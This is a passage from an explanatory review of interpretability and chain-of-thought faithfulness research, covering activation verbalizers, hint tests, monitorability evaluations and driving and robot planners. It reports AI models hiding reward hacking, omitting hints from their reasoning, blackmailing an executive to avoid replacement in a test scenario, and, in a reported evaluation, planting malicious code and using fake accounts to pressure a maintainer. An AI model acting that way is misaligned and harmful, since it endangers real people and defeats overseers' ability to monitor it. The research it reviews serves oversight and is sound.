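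Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, which came later. The verbalizers in these autoencoders start as copies of the target model, so they share most of its knowledge, and the two sources are even harder to separate. This affects one of the method's best results. Anthropic tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores a model's answers, and to hide this. An automated auditor with the autoencoder uncovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

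The verbalizer in that experiment started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it could have recalled the motive from its own training instead of reading it from the activation. A recalled motive would still help an auditor, because the model does have that motive, but it would be much weaker evidence that the motive was active when the model gave a particular answer.

*Activation oracles* are related tools that answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. The researcher can ask directly about what matters, but the oracle can also use the question to guess an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up a theory about memorable brand names.

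More encouragingly, Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Denamganaï summarizes, found that oracles could recover secrets that researchers had trained into a model. The secrets never appeared in the conversation, so no one could have found them by reading only the transcript.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described a general version of this problem, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. For each plan it considers, the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people favour plans whose predicted video looks good. But a thief could tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The AI's internal state might represent the theft even though the video doesn't show it.

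The obvious remedy is to train a *reporter* that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can provide training answers only for cases they understand, and two very different reporters could do equally well on those cases. One translates the AI's internal state into answers, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when people most need the reporter.

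Activation oracles are close to this setup, because researchers train them on questions whose answers they already know from the prompt. Natural language autoencoders don't use human answers in their main training, because the reward comes from rebuilding the activation. But they start from another model's account of what a language model must be thinking about at some point in a text. That starting point resembles the second reporter, with Claude in place of the person watching the video. Training on reconstruction can add information that no outside reader would have guessed, but Zhang and Turner's result suggests it does little to remove falsehoods, whether plausible or not.

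Denamganaï proposes testing activation-reading methods on internal states that experimenters have created. For example, they could steer a model in two different directions while keeping the transcript identical. A monitor that sees only the transcript could only guess which was which, so a method that did better must be using the activations. The experimenters would need to confirm by other means that steering had produced the intended state, and check that the steered activations were similar enough to those the verbalizer was trained on.

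### How far to rely on these tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to generate hypotheses rather than as proof, as with the rigged tool. They did the same when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions showed the model representing the user's supposed native language long before it switched. The researchers therefore suspected that faulty training examples paired English questions with foreign-language answers, and they later found such examples.

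Šekrst and Geld accept that this works for ordinary behaviour, which researchers can check in other ways. They worry about hidden goals and deliberate deception, where researchers may have no other check. Their worry seems right for claims about what a model believes, but they are too pessimistic about finding what causes its behaviour. Even when nobody can confirm that an activation is a "suspicion", an experimenter can change it and see whether the model behaves differently.

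Another way to make the text easier to check is to generate examples instead of descriptions. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction in another model's activations. Anyone can test a passage by running it through the original model. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the passages reproduced unfamiliar activations more accurately than a natural language autoencoder did. But the test confirms only that a passage produces a similar activation, so a passage about rabbits could pass whether the model was planning to write "rabbit" or had just read the word.

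Anthropic's interest in such methods has grown because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic's interpretability team noted in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey writes that the risk of missing this hidden reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

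## Reasoning models and the hints they do not mention

A model's chain-of-thought comes before its answer and can help produce it, unlike a description of an activation. *Reasoning models* are language models that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain-of-thought before answering. In the best-known test of this text, which needs no access to the model's internals, researchers change the model's answer by adding something to the question, then check whether the written reasoning mentions the addition.

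### One question asked twice

Suppose a model has to say which part of a cell packages proteins for export: (A) the ribosome, (B) the endoplasmic reticulum, (C) the Golgi apparatus or (D) the lysosome. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the following version of the test.

1. Ask the question as it stands. The model reasons in writing and picks C, which is correct.
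2. Choose one of the other options at random, say B, and put a sentence in front of the question: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Ask again. If the model picks anything other than B, leave the case out.
4. If the model picks B, check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

In its new reasoning, the model might write that proteins bound for export enter the endoplasmic reticulum, which folds them and sends them on in small sacs, so the answer is B. Those facts are right, and many readers would find the argument convincing. But the model picked C when nobody had mentioned a professor, so the reasoning probably leaves out something the answer depended on. Researchers usually call such reasoning unfaithful. They report the *acknowledgement rate*, the share of switched answers where the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

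A small change in wording can alter a model's answer at random, so a single switch does not prove that the hint worked. A switch to the hinted option is better evidence, since two other wrong options were available, but a few of these switches would have happened without the hint.

### From two models to twelve

The method dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues attributed answers to authority figures or arranged the answers to example questions in a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that these cues influenced the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the question. They cut Claude's chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them, paraphrased them or replaced them with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same through all these changes, the model can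 reach it without the text. How much the answer depended on the text varied greatly from task to task.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to two reasoning models in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

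Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models from nine families, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, metadata attached to the question, information about how a grader would score the answer, and information from an unauthorized source.

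Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge following their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) or the professor (53.9%).

Models may also mention harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A hint that agrees with the rest of the reasoning leaves little to comment on, so a low rate need not mean concealment.

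### Scoring the same answers three ways

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. The two studies used different prompts, model versions and methods of deciding what counts as an admission. Young (2026) isolated the last difference in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, by scoring the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways.

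- A program searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same program ran first, and a panel of three language models then voted on the cases it had not matched. This raised the rate to 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It said yes in 69.7% of cases.

The gap between the last two methods depends heavily on the type of hint.

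| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorized information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading information | 80.6% | 77.7% |

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the panel method found an acknowledgement in 883 cases where Sonnet didn't, and Sonnet found one in only two cases where the panel didn't. Reasoning about the cell might first note that the professor suggests B, then go through the biology and conclude from it that B is right. Such reasoning mentions the hint but doesn't present it as a reason for the answer.

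The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases, which is worse than it sounds. If each had handed out its verdicts at random, at its own usual rate, they would still have agreed on about 53.7%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The choice of method also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

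Young sensibly recommends reporting a range rather than declaring one method correct, but the methods suit different purposes. Any mention of the professor is useful for judging whether the professor could have influenced the answer. Using the text to explain the answer requires Sonnet's stricter standard, and even Sonnet can judge only what the text presents as a reason.

How often researchers find a hint mentioned also depends on which text they check. Many reasoning models produce a "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where models had followed a hint. The keywords appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword, although 93.0% of its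 thinking texts did.

These figures are rough because the keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in several thousand words of thinking text. But chance matches can't easily explain a contrast like GPT-OSS-120B's. Readers who see only a model's final answer will miss many of the influences that appear in its reasoning.

### What an omission shows

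Zaman and Srivastava object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A network's computation involves many influences at once, and a few sentences can't list them all. The text may be incomplete but still accurately reflect part of how the model reached its answer.

The researchers ran the hint test on two Llama models and a Gemma model, all fairly small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and not trained specifically for reasoning. At least 80% of switched answers came with no mention of the hint. The researchers then applied two other tests to those cases.

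One experiment replaced the whole chain-of-thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. The text evidently mattered to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. But many other answers stayed the same, so a large share of the chains neither mentioned the hint nor had a detectable effect on the answer.

In the other test, the model was trained to forget one step of its reasoning and then had to answer without any chain-of-thought. For the smallest model, at least half of the testable chains contained a step whose forgetting changed the answer. This is weaker evidence that the written text drove the answer, because it shows that the answer relied on knowledge expressed in the step, which the model could have used without writing it down.

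Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model that omits a hint once would mention it on another try. They generated 128 responses to each question, kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer, and counted the c responses among them that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The researchers averaged this over the questions. With the professor hint, the Gemma model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, extra tries made little difference.

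They interpret the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. However, this measure can rise steeply even when mentions are rare. If 10 out of 100 responses mention the professor, faithful@1 is only 0.10, but faithful@16 is about 0.84. Each response also contains its own reasoning, so a mention in one doesn't make another complete. Sampling many responses is a good way to discover that a hint can influence a model, but a person who reads only one response still has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of the professor.

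### Reasoning that a hint has nudged

More importantly, Zaman and Srivastava reply that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the text. They used mediation analysis, which separates the direct and indirect effects of a change, and found that chains of thought that never mentioned the hint carried part of its influence to the answer.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* how this influence builds up. They had a 14-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, answer each of a set of MMLU questions 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked one chain of thought in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the reasoning into a prompt without the hint.

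1. Cut the chain after its first sentence.
2. Give the model the original question, without the hint, followed by the shortened chain.
3. Let it continue 100 times and count how often it reaches the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

In the cell example, the model would see the question and a few sentences about the endoplasmic reticulum, but no mention of the professor. If the hint influenced the answer only through a bypass, these sentences would not make B more likely. In the experiment, the hinted answer became more likely as the model received more of the chain, usually without a jump at any single sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", often a sign of second thoughts, 30% less frequently when it had a hint.

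Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. The hint affects which facts the model recalls, how it presents them and whether it reconsiders, and these small effects accumulate. Some of the increase is unavoidable because the last sentences of a chain that ends in B will more or less state the answer, so the gradual rise before that point is more informative. An experimenter could also measure the bypass by making the opposite swap, leaving the hint in the prompt and supplying reasoning from a run without it.

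These chains are real steps towards the answer, but a reader can't tell from them why the reasoning favoured B. Comparing many chains can reveal influences that aren't visible in a single one. Macar and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention such influences. They generated 500 chains for each version of each résumé and grouped similar sentences. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely. The name changed how often the model wrote certain influential sentences, which helps explain the bias in its decisions.

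### Which sentences lead to blackmail

Macar and colleagues also studied a case where the model does state a reason. In a well-known test scenario, an AI agent learns that it is about to be replaced and that Kyle, the executive responsible, is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair, and their reasoning may include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader would conclude that the model blackmailed Kyle to save itself.

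To measure a sentence's influence, the researchers kept everything before it and had the model write the rest again 100 times. They did this for 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the replacement, and compared the distributions:

importance = D(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with it)

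Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Deleting a sentence once is often not enough, because a model may express the same idea a few lines later. The researchers therefore regenerated the text until the idea stayed out, and calculated a stricter score from only those chains. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that proposed a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, had more influence.

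The experiment shows that the written statements about survival did little to cause the blackmail. Macar and colleagues go further, saying this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the behaviour. Their own work on hints is a reason for caution, since an influence can shape a chain of thought without appearing in it. Removing every sentence about survival doesn't remove whatever the network computed from the news that it would be replaced.

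They also found that an edit's effect depends on where the new sentence comes from. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns and sentences taken from other models or other chains had almost no effect on blackmail. The effect was much larger when the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose one with the desired meaning. Some of these replacements eliminated blackmail. The model tended to ignore or quickly overwrite sentences that didn't fit its own reasoning, so a failed handwritten edit is weak evidence that the text has no influence.

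### When an error in the text reaches the answer

Lanham and colleagues found that the role of the text varies by task, but left open why. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) argue that it depends mainly on how difficult the task is for the model. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly in several written steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The error could be a changed number, such as a 7 in place of a 2, or a confident statement in favour of a wrong option.

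The model could carry on as if the error weren't there, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table covers school maths problems (GSM8K), academic questions (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Test | Normal accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
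| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable. A language model classified the other continuations as ignoring or correcting the error, and rewording its instructions changed the share classified as ignoring it from 4.0% to 89.2%.

The comparison across tests isn't quite fair, since the errors in GSM8K were numerical and the others verbal. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. The model followed verbal errors in only 6.5% of GSM8K cases, but numerical errors in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic. Difficulty also mattered within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format. The model followed errors in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts", a subject that was much harder for it.

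A model may also make more mistakes of its own on hard problems, even without an inserted error. Jia and Mu therefore checked whether the continuations reused words that appeared only in the inserted error. Wrong continuations did so more often than those that ignored the error. But human reviewers reclassified 40% of one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases from following the error to ignoring it, so the 40.9% may be too high. The overall pattern also appeared in a Llama model. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 followed errors less often, and its results varied less with difficulty.

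Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring models by reading their reasoning. They argue that on easy tasks the model ignores its text, so the text carries no signal, and that on hard tasks errors spread before anyone can step in. Their claim about easy tasks goes too far. Macar and colleagues' results suggest that models are particularly good at ignoring text they wouldn't have written, so a model that ignores a planted 7 may still use the correct 2 it wrote itself. It could also recalculate the number from the question, in which case the original text may have described the calculation accurately even though the model didn't need it.

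### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), as Young summarizes it, Boppana and colleagues used probes on models' activations to show that models often settle on an answer early, then keep writing reasoning that no longer contributes to it. Young also cites Ye and colleagues, who found that text has less and less influence on the answer after about 70% to 85% of the reasoning chain.

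If the model has already settled on an answer, later text that still appears to weigh the options misleads readers about when it decided. But an early probe reading may only show which answer is ahead while the model could still change course. Leela's middle layers often favour a move that the network doesn't play, and Coconut seemed to decide early or late depending on how researchers decoded its thoughts. If researchers changed the later text and the answer stayed the same, that would be better evidence that the text had stopped mattering.

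Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for a connection between the text and the model's direct answer. They ran five models with and without chain-of-thought and broke down the activations just before the answer into features, like those for "rabbit" in Claude Haiku 3.5. They then removed the features that were active in both runs from the run without reasoning and measured

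Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed)

Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability considerably, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. How closely the features matched in the two runs poorly predicted the size of this drop, so here too similarity didn't establish influence. Some of the features that mattered had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

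These results are limited evidence about whether the written reasoning affected the answer. Wang and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the shared features may partly represent that answer. In that case, removing these features would make the answer less likely even if the written reasoning had contributed nothing.

A correct answer isn't good evidence of faithful reasoning either. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) mapped which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measured how much the model's predictions also depended on other steps. When those other steps made up a larger share of what the answer depended on, uncertainty tended to be higher, but the answer was not consistently more or less likely to be right.

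### Text that helps people catch misbehaviour

Written reasoning can reveal what an agent will do even when it explains the action poorly. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will rig the tests instead of fixing a bug, then does so. It might have cheated without writing that sentence, but anyone reading it would know what to look for. By contrast, nudged reasoning can lead to the answer step by step but contain no sign of the professor's hint.

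OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats this usefulness as a separate property, *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict something of interest about an agent's behaviour. It depends on both the monitor's ability and what the agent writes. To measure it, OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds.

- Intervention evaluations change the agent's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why its behaviour changed.
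- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- Outcome evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and test whether the monitor detects it.

Monitors that read the chain-of-thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could come close to the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it needed more computation. But monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. This fits the hint experiments, in which models often presented a professor's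 view as the result of their own analysis.

OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped monitors, particularly when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit depended on reading the reasoning the model wrote before its follow-up answer. A person who asks a model to explain itself and sees only the reply therefore learns less than a monitor that can also read the reasoning.

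Reinforcement learning could teach models to leave incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning, because thoughts that lead to bad outcomes earn less reward. OpenAI followed two large training runs and found little overall change in monitorability, with some improvement early on. Two runs can't rule out a decline at larger scales, and these results are a year old. More recently, Anthropic observed that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning, which could make monitoring harder even if models remain candid in what they write.

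Good results on these tests don't establish that the text is faithful. A monitor could predict cheating from a remark that had no effect on the decision, just as the remarks about survival had little effect on blackmail. The prediction may be enough for deciding whether to stop an agent, but changing the agent's behaviour requires knowing what caused it. Otherwise, someone might waste effort removing a remark that had no effect.

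### An attack on real people

Stated reasons can be just as unreliable when an agent acts in the world. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people outside the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which was running the evaluation, reports that the model also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

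Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and compared the model's actions with its answers to direct questions. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

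In its reasoning during the replays, however, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Someone who read only that reasoning would think the model attacked because it believed nobody real was involved, but its direct answers don't fit that explanation. The model may have judged the situation differently once a question drew attention to the people affected, or the reasoning may have been an excuse. Either way, neither its reasoning during the task nor its answers outside the task reliably predicted what it would do.

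## Robots and driving systems that write out a plan before they move

Some robots and driving systems also write out their reasoning before they act. A *vision-language-action model* is a language model that takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements, such as small shifts of a gripper or the points a car should pass through over the next few seconds. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Zawalski and colleagues trained one to write out its reasoning before each action. The language models inside such systems were too small to reason well when asked to think step by step without training for it. So the researchers used other pretrained models to add text about plans, sub-tasks, motions and visible objects to existing robot recordings, and trained their model on the result.

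For example, a robot arm controlled by DeepThinkVLA might be told to turn on a stove. The model writes that the stove is on the table, its knob needs turning and the arm is nearby. It then outputs ten small movements, looks again and writes new text.

Let o be the images and instruction, z the text and a the action. The model computes

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z, o)

The last factor contains the image o as well as the text z, so the network can work out the movement from the image and ignore the text it has just written. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this, because in the recordings both the text and the movement fit the scene.

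### Overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right"

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which only has to improve performance. Their driving planner writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre from a fixed list (z₃), then outputs 24 points for the car to pass through. In the strictest kind of faithful planner, each step depends only on the one before it:

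p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃)

Suppose the planner has written "lane keeping" and an experimenter replaces this with "turn right". A faithful planner must produce a path that turns right, even if the image calls for staying in the lane. If the path still follows the lane, the image has influenced it through a route that bypasses the written plan.

No practical driving system could meet this standard exactly, because "turn right" doesn't specify how sharp the bend is or where it begins. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) makes a similar point about robots, that language describes precise geometry poorly and one written step can cover many short bursts of movement. A more realistic standard would require the text to determine the manoeuvre but allow the details to come from the image.

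The overwriting test is hard to use as a training objective, so Foutter and colleagues use five consistency checks instead. They compare the image with the scene description, the description with the justification, the justification with the manoeuvre, and the path with both the manoeuvre and the justification. They argue that a faithful planner would pass all five, but that passing doesn't prove faithfulness, since a planner could compute its path from the image and write text to match.

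They are right that consistency isn't sufficient. It is necessary only if the planner sees the scene correctly and uses words in their ordinary sense. A planner might mistake a van in the next lane for one in its own, write that the van is in the way, and brake for that reason. Its text would reflect its decision but fail to match the image. The checks therefore also measure how accurately the text describes the scene.

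### Training for consistent reasoning

Reinforcement learning can improve a car's path without improving its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare versions of Alpamayo, Nvidia's open driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene, and the researchers measured how far each path was from the recorded one. The path improved most reliably where the later version reasoned better. But it often improved where neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and even where the earlier version reasoned better.

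This is only weak evidence that Alpamayo ignores its text. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to carry out the same plan more precisely, and dividing 200 samples into several categories leaves few in each.

The researchers then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five kinds of consistency, using 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the kind of consistency. The researchers rewarded their own planner for consistency, as judged by Pinocchio, as well as for accurate paths. The table gives results on about 20,000 German driving scenes, with Gemini as the judge.

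| Reward in training | Consistent overall | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Accurate path, and reasoning that matches a reference | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate path, and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between 61.4% and the two rows above it. The scores measure how often Gemini found the text and path consistent. Gemini also supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from, so the planner was partly trained to score well on this measure. The figures did not come from overwriting the text and checking whether the path changed.

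A third headline figure, a 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness, comes from 66 scenes to which Gemini added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The Pinocchio-trained planner's reasoning and path both responded appropriately and agreed with each other in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. These counts are too small to establish a difference.

Scored separately, the planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its reasoning in only 18.2%. So in at least 13.6% of scenes, the path responded but the reasoning didn't. Some of those paths may have looked appropriate by luck, but we would expect this gap if the image can affect the path without going through the text.

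### Checking movements against the plan

Another way to make text and movement agree is to reject movements that don't fit the text, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) do with their method SEAL in *Do What You Say*. They call a robot's reasoning faithful if its movements achieve what the text describes, whatever caused them. On one set of familiar tasks, their robot's written plans were always correct and most failures came from the movements. For example, the robot might write that it needs to pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead.

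1. The robot writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements, and a simulator plays each one forward until the robot would write again.
3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, compares the simulated result with the written step and answers yes or no.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks. With ten candidates instead of one, it improved by up to 15% on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, over 17% more than the next-best method.

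These results show how an engineer can give the text influence over the robot's actions, though they don't show that the network itself uses the text. If the plan changes from soup to butter, GPT-4o should start rejecting sequences that pick up the soup, even if the network generates its candidates without regard to the plan. This works only if at least one of the ten candidates fits the plan and the forecast of each candidate's result is good. Wu and colleagues got their forecasts by running copies of the simulated environment. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital replica of its surroundings, either of which could introduce errors.

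### Rewriting a car's reasoning

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the text inside driving models and measured how the planned path changed. As a control, they removed each model's own text and put it back, which changed nothing.

A model called ORION would seem trustworthy if judged by whether its text agreed with its movement. Its text and speed matched in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo 1.5, the match rate fell to 13% in one situation, partly because the car slowed early and the model was still writing instructions to brake when the car was already crawling.

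The edits supported the opposite conclusion. When the researchers wrote instructions for ORION to brake or accelerate, only the instruction to accelerate made it brake more than usual. They then took text ORION had written when it braked and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road.

| Text inserted into ORION | Steps where the planned distance shrank | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
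| Its own braking text | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

ORION's text affects its path, but not through what the words mean to a reader. The text and movement usually agree, which must be mostly because the camera image influences both. An experimenter who tried only the braking text would have seen the car slow down and wrongly concluded that it was following the plan.

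Alpamayo 1.5's plans changed with the meaning of the text. On the same kind of empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres, text about a pedestrian ahead shortened it by 0.35 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the text about a car was inserted at every step, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds.

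Nguyen and colleagues also put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car always stopped without the inserted text, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three out of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, so the image can override the text when the danger is visually obvious.

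Alpamayo had trained on real roads, and the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made it rely on text more than usual. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with 888 clips from an Nvidia driving dataset. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, but it was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. With corrected text, it planned to slow to a stop, and its path error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

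They also trained a second model to detect faulty reasoning as it was being written and steer the next words towards a better continuation. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by a language model. On the 300 clips where Alpamayo normally strayed furthest from the recorded path, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Almost any change looks helpful when tested on a system's worst cases, but this probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because choosing the best of four complete texts left collisions at 15.3%. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

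The driving policy was otherwise unchanged, so these differences come from the text. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in an earlier version of Alpamayo. They attribute the later version's stronger effects to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between reasoning and action. That is plausible, but the later version also had a stronger base model and more training data.

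### Rewriting a robot arm's reasoning

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Zawalski and colleagues' original work, correcting the robot's written reasoning with human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Trinh and colleagues tested what happens when the written reasoning and the instruction name different objects. They used DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the camera image can't reveal which task the robot should do. They swapped object names in the instruction, the written reasoning or both, and ran 600 trials of each combination.

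| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Swapping objects in the instruction lowered performance by 85.8 points. Keeping the correct reasoning text in place reduced the drop to 38.0 points, so by the same calculation as for networks A and B at the start, the text accounted for about 56% of the drop. The correct text helped on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. But before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that a drop of only 5 to 15 points would remain, so they had expected the text to matter more than it did.

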